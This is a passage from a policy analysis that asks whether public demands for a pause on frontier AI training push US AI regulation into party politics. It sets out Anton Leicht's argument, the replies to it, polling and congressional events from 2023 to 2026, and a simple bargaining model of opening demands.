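# Does calling for a pause on frontier AI development backfire by making AI regulation partisan?

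## What a pause is, and what it would mean for the demand to backfire

A pause on frontier AI development is a halt to training the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, either for a fixed period or until developers and governments have met certain conditions. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these systems. Since 2023 a number of researchers and campaigners, joined more recently by a few members of the US Congress, have asked governments to impose such a halt. Other people who also worry about AI think this demand backfires by tying AI regulation to one political party, rousing opponents and losing votes that more modest rules need to pass. The campaigners answer that modest rules make no progress until someone asks for more.

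A pause imposed by law is a moratorium on training. Moderate rules leave training legal but require developers to test their systems, report on them, allow audits or protect whistleblowers.

### What a pause would stop

The first large public call for a pause was fairly narrow. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not act quickly. Work on smaller systems could continue. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published days later, explained that people could also keep using anything already on the market and that the request concerned only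 "a very small pool of actors".

In the same letter, the signatories also asked for moderate measures: new regulators, audits, tracking of large stocks of computing power and liability for harm. The demands for a pause and for ordinary regulation therefore reached the public together, which makes it harder to say which of them people later reacted to.

A pause on "more powerful" systems needs a measure of power. The usual one is compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a system. The institute suggested a compute threshold without naming a figure. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that began in 2023, proposed 10^25 FLOP, with a model's size and its expected capabilities as alternative triggers.

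Stopping large training runs does not stop research, so it may delay dangerous capabilities only slightly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model, the first stage of building it, until at least January 2027. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that this six-week delay, with the company's other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thought the model behind the figure gave slightly too low an estimate. Some advocates therefore want a pause to cover research as well as training.

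Anthropic's delay is one company's own decision, and no law requires it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general halt, and Lifland quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei favours pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as controlling when AI systems above a given capability level come into being. According to the paper, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support the idea. Very slow pacing shades into a pause, but most people who ask for pacing are not asking for a stop.

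### The main versions

The 2023 letter is the standard example of a pause with a fixed term. Its six-month length had a political purpose, since the Future of Life Institute argued that this was too short for other countries to catch up. The institute also conceded that the safety work it hoped for would take longer than six months.

Other proposals have no end date and run until someone shows that the technology is safe. PauseAI wants training above its threshold to stop until developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and accepts that this may never happen. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, another Future of Life Institute project, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong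 public buy-in". Signatories disagree about whether this is a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Hardin (2026) quotes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. This disagreement makes political reactions harder to study, because a voter who hears "ban" and a voter who hears "adequate safety measures" are reacting to different things.

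A treaty is a way to enforce a pause, with either kind of time limit. The reason to want one is that a country that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guess that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's figure, and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit, so nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale. Inspectors would track AI chips, and anyone holding more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility.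 The arrangement could last decades, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Some proposed treaties are milder. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposes that states sign a treaty now but halt unsafe training only once AI systems come too close to escaping human control. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a global moratorium on dangerous AI development by limiting the computing power used for it.

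The remaining version is a moratorium on new or expanded data centres, the warehouses of chips on which companies train and run AI. Companies could keep training in the centres they already have, so it would constrain them later than a ban on training runs would. It also draws support from people with other grievances. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensured that AI was safe, that workers shared in the gains and that data centres did not push up electricity prices.

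The public demands came over three and a half years. The open letter appeared in March 2023 and drew about 31,800 signatures. PauseAI dates its first protest to 19 May 2023, at Google DeepMind in London. Its largest, a march through London in February 2026, had about 300 people at its peak, by Transformer's estimate in *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. The superintelligence statement came out on 22 October 2025, and its first signatories included the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. In 2026 the demand reached Congress in two bills. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act was announced in March, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

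### Partisan, unpopular with industry, or just controversial

A question divides the parties when Democrats and Republicans answer it differently. The simplest measure is the party gap, the difference in percentage points between the shares of each party giving the same answer. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favour a rule, the gap is 20 points, even though most people in both parties want the rule. If exactly half of each party favours it, the gap is zero, even though the public is evenly split. The second case is controversy without partisanship, and people often confuse the two. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) uses "polarization" to describe a Politico poll in which Americans split over whether to slow AI down at the risk of falling behind other countries. A split public does not by itself show a party gap, though some of this split probably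 does follow party, because Trump voters put particular weight on keeping the lead.

Other issues set the public against an industry. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, argued that large majorities of both parties' voters want politicians to stand up to AI companies and that politicians of both parties are afraid to. Local votes are consistent with this argument. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted 40 of 41 data-centre ballot measures going against the industry in November 2026. An issue like this can lead to intense lobbying and deadlock in Congress even when the two parties' voters hardly differ on it.

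Politicians divide along different lines. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described President Trump's position as "all gas, no brakes" and thought consensus on federal AI regulation almost unimaginable that year. But Democrats did not unite behind a pause. Otterbein and Thompson (2026) found in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* that the party's likely presidential candidates avoided the subject when Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, pushed for a pause. A demand can cause disagreement within one party without setting the two parties against each other.

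Voters rarely study AI policy, and many will base their view on a party cue, a signal of where their party or its leader stands. Early polls on a pause gave no such cue. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause, the question attributed the idea to "more than 1,000 technology leaders". Sanders is now the best-known sponsor of a pause in Congress, and the worry is that Republicans will reject it, and perhaps AI regulation in general, because of that association. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, garrison (2026) disagrees, arguing that a partisan who takes up a popular idea benefits without hurting the idea. One of his examples is the right-wing commentators who applauded Sanders for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras. This is an anecdote about another issue, but it shows that people don't always reject a position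 because a politician from the other side supports it.

Those who defend the demand usually have a different mechanism in mind, the Overton window, which is the range of policies politicians can back without seeming extreme. Joseph Overton, who developed the idea at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, needed to explain to donors why they should fund ideas when only politicians can pass laws. He argued that politicians can pass only what they can support without endangering their re-election, so whoever changes that range changes what becomes law. If calls for a pause widen the range, mandatory audits start to look moderate.

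### Four tests

In this report, the demand for a pause backfires if it leaves AI regulation weaker or less likely than it would have been without the demand. PauseAI uses the word differently when it warns that a badly designed pause "can backfire", referring to the effects of the policy once it is in force. Whether a pause would be good policy is a separate question. Someone can think a pause would be excellent but that asking for it in public is a blunder, or consider a pause unworkable and still be glad that somebody is asking for it. PauseAI's own organisers partly separate these questions. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", chosen partly because a movement needs one clear demand.

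Four things would count as evidence of backfire.

1. The party gap widens because Republicans turn away. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans favour mandatory safety testing. If the figures move to 90% and 70%, the gap has grown from 5 points to 20 and testing has lost nobody. If they move to 75% and 55%, the gap is also 20 points, and this time there is damage. The question also has to be about moderate rules. Republicans who dislike a pause but still want testing have cost testing nothing.

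2. Politicians sort by party. Legislators may begin to vote, sponsor bills and speak along party lines on AI even while their voters stay put. Party-line support for a pause bill is weak evidence of this, because bold bills often start on one side. The sorting has to spread to testing, reporting and the rest.

3. Opponents mobilise because of the demand. Money and lobbying against AI regulation are easy to find: Gage put spending by super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend without limit) of the "Tech Right" at $27.9 million in the 2026 midterms. The reason for the spending is harder to establish. By her account these donors want one federal law to override the states' AI laws, which gives them cause to fight moderate state rules whether or not anybody mentions a pause.

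4. Moderate rules lose votes they would have had. This test comes closest to the definition, and the other three matter mainly as ways of getting there. Voters can drift apart and donors can spend freely without changing one vote on an audit bill. The result can also go the other way. Social scientists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderates the radical flank effect, and when it is positive the moderate rules gain votes.

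### The missing comparison

All four tests depend on what would have happened if nobody had demanded a pause. No one can observe that, and comparing AI politics before and after the demand is a poor substitute because so much else changed in the same years.

Both supporters and critics of a pause have trouble showing what the demand for one caused. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, the pause campaigner Holly Elmore writes that over three years the idea of pausing AI went from all but impossible, according to the experts she consulted, to nearly mainstream. She cites the former Republican presidential candidate Mitt Romney calling AI extinction risk an urgent national priority. But AI systems also became far more capable in those three years, and that alone might have moved Romney. Critics face the same difficulty when a moderate bill fails. Cappelletti notes that Congress has struggled to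 agree even on AI rules much less sweeping than the Sanders-Casar bill, so a failed audit bill might have failed anyway. A fall in Republican support could come from the demand for a pause, the president's enthusiasm for AI, or fear of China.

"Without the demand" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the campaigners do nothing, or that they spend the same effort on testing and whistleblower laws. The second comparison is the one that matters to a funder choosing between campaigns. Calling for a pause might do better than doing nothing and worse than the alternative campaign. And if the established groups had never mentioned a pause, Sanders or somebody else might have called for one anyway.

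Experiments come nearest to solving this. A researcher can show the demand to a random half of the participants and compare their support for moderate rules with that of the half who didn't see it. But this measures how individuals react to a message over a few minutes, and the sample doesn't include legislators or donors. The voting record does cover legislators, but it has no control group. Campaigns on other issues can be followed from start to finish, but they differ from AI in ways that nobody can fully adjust for. In the United States, there was also hardly any period in which the public argued about frontier AI without a call to pause it, because the open letter came only four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The closest available baseline is the three years between the letter and the 2026 bills, when the demand was public but its sponsors in Congress had not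 yet given it a party label.

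## The argument that calling for a pause makes AI regulation partisan

Anton Leicht's *Press Play To Continue* makes the fullest case that calling for a pause backfires. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the essay on 31 March 2026, the week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium. He is fairly optimistic about how AI is going, but the argument doesn't depend on that. He says that even people who care mainly, or only, about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause because of the political effects of demanding one.

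Leicht wants to protect a slower programme of moderate rules. Governments would first require transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. They would then build a supervised market for independent audits, and decide on further rules only after seeing the auditors' findings. He thinks this could work within months to years, and that the main threat to it is an upheaval that subjects such rules to the standards of a presidential primary.

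The argument, with additions from others who share the worry, is as follows. The first politicians to adopt a pause tie it to their party. The populists on the left and right who like it cannot pass it. Moderates condemn it to show that they are reasonable, and moderate rules lose support because people associate them with it. Opponents of regulation get an easy target. These steps mostly assume that a pause bill fails. If one passes, those who make the argument expect a poor version shaped by other people's grievances.

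### The first sponsors give the demand a party label

*Seductive Salience* argues that when an issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to whatever they already campaign on. In Leicht's main example, Sanders's long fight against corporate power led him to support a pause, just as Senator Josh Hawley's hostility to big technology companies led him to criticize AI laboratories. Leicht argues that the fate of Sanders's proposal then depends much more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on anything technical. This implies that calling for a pause backfires only if voters and legislators judge AI proposals by their sponsors and don't distinguish a pause from other measures, such as a testing requirement.

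But many Republicans already saw AI policy as a Democratic issue before a pause bill reached Congress, because a Democratic administration had acted on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025, was a moderate measure that asked for testing and reports, and its supporters had tried to sound as technocratic as they could. People who work on AI policy disagree about how firmly Republicans hold this view. One lobbyist for AI safety found Republican congressional staff in 2025 quite open to reducing catastrophic risks and mostly waiting to hear the White House's position. The lobbyist recommended insisting on co-sponsors from both parties for every bill. If the lobbyist is right, a bill's sponsors matter more than how much it demands, and an audit bill backed only by Democrats could do more to make AI regulation partisan than a pause bill with a Republican co-sponsor.

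Republicans also have their own reasons to resist AI regulation. Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, points out that turning against AI would break the party's alliance with technology investors on the right and cost it a good deal of donor money. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation. Both obstacles would exist without a pause campaign. Leicht also concedes that Sanders's wing of the Democratic Party would have taken some anti-AI position anyway, and calls the contribution of AI safety advocates "real if hard-to-size". The campaigners are therefore only partly responsible for whatever partisan label Sanders has given the issue.

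Bringing AI into politics may not drive people apart, either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about AI, automation and the economy in several countries. The narratives moved policy preferences in the expected directions, but they also lowered support for the most extreme petitions, which reduced polarisation. The narratives were about economic effects rather than halting AI, so the finding is only loosely relevant to a pause.

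### A populist coalition cannot supply 60 votes

Support for a pause comes from both ends of politics, which Leicht calls a horseshoe, and he thinks this kind of bipartisanship differs from the kind that passes laws. Sanders and Hawley have agreed before, on capping credit-card interest rates and on sending people cash during a period of inflation, and got almost nowhere. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and reach a vote, so moderates can block them, and moderates may even read the alliance as a sign that nobody serious is involved. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reported that both men wanted to put the brakes on AI. Campaigners could take that as proof of broad appeal, but on Leicht's account it would make moderates more nervous.

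Leicht has to explain why a similar coalition, with Bannon prominent in it, helped to persuade 99 senators in 2025 to strike out a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He argues that coalitions can easily unite to block something, because their members need only dislike the same proposal. To pass a pause, they would have to agree on what to halt, for how long and on what terms work could resume. This seems right to me as a general account of coalitions, and it is the best part of this step of his argument.

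The most detailed reply, a post called *contra leicht on ai pauses*, objects that Leicht treats the political climate as fixed. It cites the polling firm Blue Rose Research for the claim that AI is gaining importance with voters faster than any other issue. Pause advocates are betting that moderates will come to fear AI, in which case the votes would no longer have to come from the two ends of the political spectrum. There were signs of this by September 2026. Basu quotes Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, as convinced that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. However, Rogers credited a warning from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rather than the campaigners, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium the same week. While Trump is president, a pause would also have to survive his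 veto, which takes two thirds of both chambers to override, so sixty votes in the Senate may not be enough.

A failed pause bill backfires only if it changes how legislators see other AI bills. If it gets 20 votes and legislators then return to the audit bill they were discussing before, the campaigners have lost some time, but the audit bill is no less likely to pass.

### Moderates condemn the pause, and moderate rules suffer with it

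Leicht expects legislators who want to regulate AI to oppose a pause to show that they aren't hostile to technology. For such a senator, he writes, "there will be no cheaper signal" than opposing the data-centre moratorium, because doing so reassures donors and commits the senator to nothing. Leicht takes some moderate Democrats' scorn for the moratorium bill as a sign that this had already begun.

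Calls for a pause are said to harm moderate rules by association. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) argues that few people outside the field know who believes what within it, so the most visible activists will define "AI safety" for everyone else. If the same funders pay for protests and for policy research, opponents can easily link the two. Leicht adds that organised campaigning can make genuine public support look manufactured. In his view, the 2025 vote on state laws went so well because senators believed the public anger was spontaneous. He also reports that senior Trump administration officials already dismiss much of the advice they can trace to large AI safety funders.

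Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion from the habits of policymakers, who have little time and so rely on signals of credibility and consensus. An advocate who proposes something that sounds unreasonable may make them less willing to listen to the advocate's other ideas, or to the advocate's allies. Levin prefers small wins because each one does some good, is hard to undo and leaves less to ask for later. His example was the reporting requirement in Biden's order, which gave officials the authority and staff to collect information about frontier models, so that a later law could expand an existing function instead of creating one. But the requirement rested on one president's signature and proved easy to undo when Trump revoked the order. A statute would have been a better test of Levin's idea.

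Other people with experience of Washington disputed Levin's picture. One had asked somewhere between 20 and 40 policymakers what made a meeting feel like a waste of time. They complained about visitors who didn't understand how decisions get made, and none mentioned ideas that were too radical. Another noted that Congress now passes few bills, and that those it does pass tend to be either very large or packages of many proposals, which doesn't favor modest stand-alone bills. But small proposals can be included in the packages, so this only partly supports asking for big changes. Levin answered that a radical proposal needs better explanation and usually more complicated law, which makes the faults policymakers complain about more likely. He also said that he regularly heard talk of "bombing datacenters", a reference to a 2023 magazine article by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sometimes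 it seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, but people often used it as evidence that those worried about AI were not worth listening to. Both sides relied on anecdotes, and Levin himself asked for systematic evidence.

Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, accepts strict rules and objects only to the word "pause". He compares AI with housing in England, where, he writes, the most effective opponents of building call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England. Without having to argue against houses, their campaigns in the 1940s helped to create a planning system that allows houses only when they are in the public interest, and often on onerous conditions. Clare suggests similarly asking for safety audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risk and compensation for people whose work AI replaces. Under such rules, a company that could not show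 its system was safe would not release it.

Readers of Clare's post replied that builders are much weaker than AI companies and that no country fears losing a housing race. They also pointed out that opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had said openly what they were against. English planning rules have force because officials can refuse permission. If AI rules gave officials the same power, companies would see them as a pause whatever their sponsors called them, and weaker rules would not do what Clare wants.

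Leicht's two claims about moderates are also in tension. Suppose a senator condemns the pause and proposes mandatory testing. If colleagues accept the distinction, the pause has made testing look moderate and may have won it votes. Testing loses support only if they treat the two as the same, in which case condemning the pause was not much use as a signal. Leicht avoids this problem by denying that any moderate wing shares enough of the campaigners' aims to benefit, but that depends on the views of particular senators, which may change.

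Moderate proposals have had mixed results since March 2026. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said he and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar did not yet have a bipartisan agreement on their bill. Leicht would predict a stalled negotiation, but one would also expect it with a president opposed to regulation. By December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described members of both parties organising around the subject, while the Sanders bills were still pending.

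Moderate rules could also lose votes on the left, though Leicht says less about this. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the party was split between compromise and sweeping regulation, and that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft. If a bold demand persuades Democrats to hold out for more, an audit bill can fail even if it keeps all its Republican support.

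### Opponents gain an easy target

Movements need awkward allies, and some of their members will say foolish things in public. Opponents can hold both against everyone who wants AI regulation. Publicly supporting a pause also gives opponents a more specific argument. If a supporter later asks only for reporting rules, a lobbyist can say that the real aim is to throw away America's lead over China.

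But opponents were already fighting bills milder than a pause. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required safety precautions from developers of the largest models but would not have halted training. Industry opponents attacked it hard, in ways its supporters considered dishonest, and the governor vetoed it.

The election money followed the same pattern. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the first big AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. That was seven months before the data-centre moratorium bill. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York. He was targeted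 for a moderate step, writing an AI regulation bill in the state legislature (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which supports tighter rules and has money from Anthropic's chief executive, together spent $21.3 million for and against Bores, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. He lost, and later said the spending had served to "elevate the issue of AI".

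The open letter came out more than two years before August 2025, so the demand for a pause may still have influenced some donors. But they spent their money opposing a legislator who wrote a moderate bill, which suggests that moderate bills were enough to provoke them.

The autumn of 2026 offered a better test, because the Sanders-Casar bill gave the industry a clear target. Yet the AI super PACs pulled back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realised how far the public had turned against AI. After the vote, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most of the Republicans the groups had backed lost. This is evidence against the idea that calling for a pause helps the industry in elections. It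 doesn't show whether the call helps lobbyists in private meetings, where nobody publishes the arguments.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht also allows that industry opposition can drive public campaigning, because stirring up the public is a rational reaction for people who want regulation if companies look set to oppose every compromise. He would rather have both sides strike a deal while the subject is still obscure, and he blames both industry and campaigners for the lack of one. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* disagrees about involving the public, and suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

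### If a pause passes, other grievances shape it

Leicht argues that even if some shock did unite the whole coalition, people worried about extinction would be among its weakest members, because jobs, inequality and the environment have bigger lobbies and more voters behind them. Safety campaigners would lose in the bargaining over details. They might get a halt to construction without the ban on exporting chips, or limits on releasing AI systems without limits on what companies develop internally.

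Timing makes this worse, because politicians would want a victory before the 2028 presidential primaries and a treaty could take years. Leicht therefore expects a pause in the United States alone, after which chips, capital and talent would move to whichever country declined to join. He thinks such a pause would be worse than none, because democracies would give up their control of the technology and the dangerous work would continue elsewhere.

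*We're Not Ready*, a post by someone who thinks a well-made moratorium could do good, raises a similar fear. It suggests, with little confidence, that a pause based on executive orders would be bad if the next party in power was likely to overturn them, enforcement was patchy, and hardware and algorithms kept improving. In that case, partisanship could undermine a pause even after its supporters had secured it.

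*Contra leicht on ai pauses* replies that the national security establishment would strongly resist a unilateral American pause, and that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answers persuasively in the comments that this would require officials powerful enough to delay a popular law for months or years but unable or unwilling to kill it. A president is also likely to feel the same pressure that had just moved 60 senators. The critics are more convincing about the content of the bill. One commenter pointed out that the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium already includes export controls, so this part of the safety agenda survived at least into a first draft. Leicht doubts that the controls would work for long, because supply chains move and chips already abroad could be gathered in one place.

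The post also calls it implausible that campaigners would be strong enough to popularise a pause but too weak to influence its terms. Leicht finds this quite plausible for a junior partner in a large coalition. In the same exchange he agrees that a movement against AI will arise whether or not safety advocates join it, and says he objects to tying fears of extinction to that movement. His objection, that safety advocates' concerns will fare worse, is much narrower than the claim that calling for a pause damages AI regulation.

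There is a little evidence that more familiar grievances come first. In late September, News From The States judged in *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) that Congress could plausibly pass only one AI measure before the election, a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs.

### Alarm may persuade governments to race

Some supporters of a pause worry that campaigning for one could lead governments to race to build powerful AI, whether or not the issue becomes partisan. One of them, who put the chance that such campaigning does more good than harm at about 50:50, based this worry on the field's history. Early warnings about powerful AI persuaded many people that nobody should build it, but they also persuaded a few that they had better build it first, and those few started the present race between companies. The same warnings might persuade some governments to do likewise, and a government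 can do far more damage than a start-up.

The usual answer is that the race is already on, so there is little left to provoke. One respondent even suggested that government projects might slow AI development by splitting the available talent and chips, and argued that the chance of governments working towards a treaty outweighs the risk of their joining the race. The original writer responded that attention to AI could still rise a long way, which was true then but is less true now. Trump's position suggests that a government can race without being alarmed. Basu reports that he dismissed the new safety warnings and said "Whoever wins AI wins" in the same speech.

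### What would confirm or refute each step

Calling for a pause backfires only if it hurts moderate rules, so the most useful evidence comes from bills on testing, reporting and audits, compared where possible with bills that have no link to a pause.

| Step | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The first sponsors give AI regulation a party label | Republicans turn against testing rules after learning that Sanders wants a pause | They react just as badly to any AI bill with a Democratic sponsor |
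| Populists cannot supply 60 votes | Support stays at the two ends of politics even after a serious AI accident | Moderate senators from both parties sponsor a pause |
| Moderates condemn the pause and moderate rules suffer | Senators who had backed a testing bill drop it as too close to a pause | Senators attack the pause and vote for testing |
| Opponents gain an easy target | Appeals that mention a pause raise more money than appeals about state rules | Opponents spend as much to defeat bills that nobody connects with a pause |
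| Other grievances shape what passes | A pause bill gains votes as it sheds export controls and limits on internal development | It gains votes with those parts intact |
| Alarm provokes racing | Officials starting a national AI project cite the campaigners' warnings | They cite a rival country's progress |

Senators' explanations for their votes will need to be checked against their records, because a senator who never wanted mandatory testing can blame the pause for a "no" vote. Only senators who supported testing before the pause bills and opposed it afterwards provide much evidence that the demand for a pause changed their votes.

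## The argument that policy will not move without the demand

People who call publicly for a pause think moderate rules will get nowhere unless somebody asks for more. They make five claims, and one can accept some without the others. A bold demand makes moderate rules look reasonable. Over several years, it widens the range of policies that politicians can support. A bold demand also attracts volunteers and attention that technical proposals do not. Asking for less gains little, because the industry fights mild bills just as hard. Finally, anyone who believes a pause is necessary ought to say so, because hiding the belief misleads lawmakers. This last claim is partly moral, so it could be true even if publicly demanding a pause is bad tactics.

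### A bold demand makes moderate rules look reasonable

Many pause campaigners take their idea of the radical flank effect from animal advocacy. They argue that meat companies agree to welfare reforms more readily when other activists are breaking into farms at night to film the animals and take some away. The groups don't need to coordinate. For example, the Good Food Institute could celebrate when the meat producer Tyson Foods invested in a clean-meat start-up, while the Humane League targeted Tyson on social media. Similarly, an AI company facing demands for a halt might be glad to talk to a group that only wants audits.

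But radicals in the same movement have also harmed moderates. Fairly sympathetic people often told one campaigner for a ban on fur farming that they disliked the campaign's tactics, meaning throwing paint on fur coats and letting animals out of their cages. The campaigner's organisation had never done either. Researchers have tested both effects in experiments, which are better evidence than these stories.

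Leicht accepts that radical flanks can work, but says they need a moderate wing that shares their broad goals and prefers softer means, which he thinks the pause movement lacks. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their data-centre moratorium, moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman dismissed it within hours as "idiocy" and "China First" instead of offering a gentler version. Leicht thinks Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI proposal hardly seemed to be about the same concerns. He adds that climate activists can welcome almost any measure that cuts emissions, whereas a moderate who borrows from the pause movement will probably take the popular worry about jobs and drop the one about catastrophe.

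Leicht is right about how those senators reacted, but he fits his own definition of a moderate wing, since he wants to reduce catastrophic risks through reporting rules and audits. Some scientists are in a similar position. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, says that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, deliberately keep their distance from the group's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. So there are moderates who could benefit from a radical flank, though mostly outside Congress. Leicht grants that good policy needs overreaching proposals to contrast with, and that the debate in Congress had mostly been between fairly moderate safety positions and opposition to any regulation. He would have preferred a sounder radical proposal that got less attention and had fewer ties to the political fringes. He therefore objects more to Sanders's bill and its supporters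 than to having a radical flank.

In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, Simon Lermen describes the reverse tactic. Somebody who wants to defeat a sensible position can make it look extreme by inventing a new position in the middle. In his example, a group is exploring a cave when stones start to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure and others want to leave. The moderates propose helmets and a slower descent, and they dismiss those who want to leave as "cave doomers". Then a large rock falls, which might have persuaded everybody to turn back, but instead the moderates finally get the reckless treasure hunters to put on helmets.

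Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe, who advocate a halt, think this has happened with AI. Their example is the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more powerful systems while promising safety measures to match. Leahy and Gabe complain that Amodei used such policies to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position, and that the research group ARC described its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

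The effect Lermen describes gives pause advocates a reason to resent moderates, but it is not evidence that demanding a pause hurts moderate rules. If scaling policies won support because they looked moderate next to a moratorium, then the demand for a moratorium helped those policies, as the radical flank effect predicts, even though pause advocates didn't get the pause they wanted.

### When an extreme opening demand pays

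A bargaining example shows why both sides of the debate can be right. Suppose the sponsors of an AI bill are negotiating with AI companies over how strict it should be, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a pause), where each additional point costs the companies the same amount. The companies want one federal law to replace many state laws, and they will accept a strictness of up to 50 to get it. The companies first offer 10, and the negotiators usually settle halfway between their opening positions.

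| Sponsors open at | Halfway point | The most the companies will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 50 | Deal at 25 |
| 80 | 45 | 50 | Deal at 45 |
| 100 | 55 | 50 | Talks end |
| 100 | 55 | 70, because they fear a pause if talks fail | Deal at 55 |
| 40 | 25 | 20, because they think any rule will lead to a pause | Talks end |

Opening at 80 instead of 40 raises the settlement from 25 to 45. Opening at 100 puts the halfway point above the companies' limit, so the talks fail unless the sponsors come down, which is difficult if their supporters see any retreat as a betrayal. The companies may also walk out over a demand for 80, but as long as the chance of that is below about 44%, the sponsors still do better on average than by opening at 40.

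A pause campaign can also change the companies' limit. If they think failed talks would bring a one-in-five chance of a pause, failure carries an expected loss of 20 points, so they should accept a strictness of up to 70. If they put the chance at one in a hundred, the limit rises by only one point. A demand that nobody expects to succeed is therefore a weak threat, although it may still make other proposals look mild. In the last row, the campaign backfires. The sponsors ask for no more than in the first row, but the companies now believe that any rule is a step towards a pause, so a deal that was available no longer is.

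In real politics the campaigners and the bill's sponsors are different people. A senator can point to the campaigners as the alternative to a deal, but she can't promise that they will stop once the deal is signed, which makes the deal worth less to the companies. The example also assumes that stricter is always better. Leicht would disagree, because he thinks a pause in the United States alone would be worse than no pause.

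### The range of acceptable policies widens over time

A demand that fails this year may still make a later one easier. Elmore, the pause campaigner, thinks people underrate shifts in opinion because they forget what they used to believe. She writes that in 2000 almost nobody older than her in her circle supported same-sex marriage, and many thought civil unions should be enough. After opinion shifted, most of them sincerely didn't remember having felt that way. She expects people to forget their earlier views on AI in the same way.

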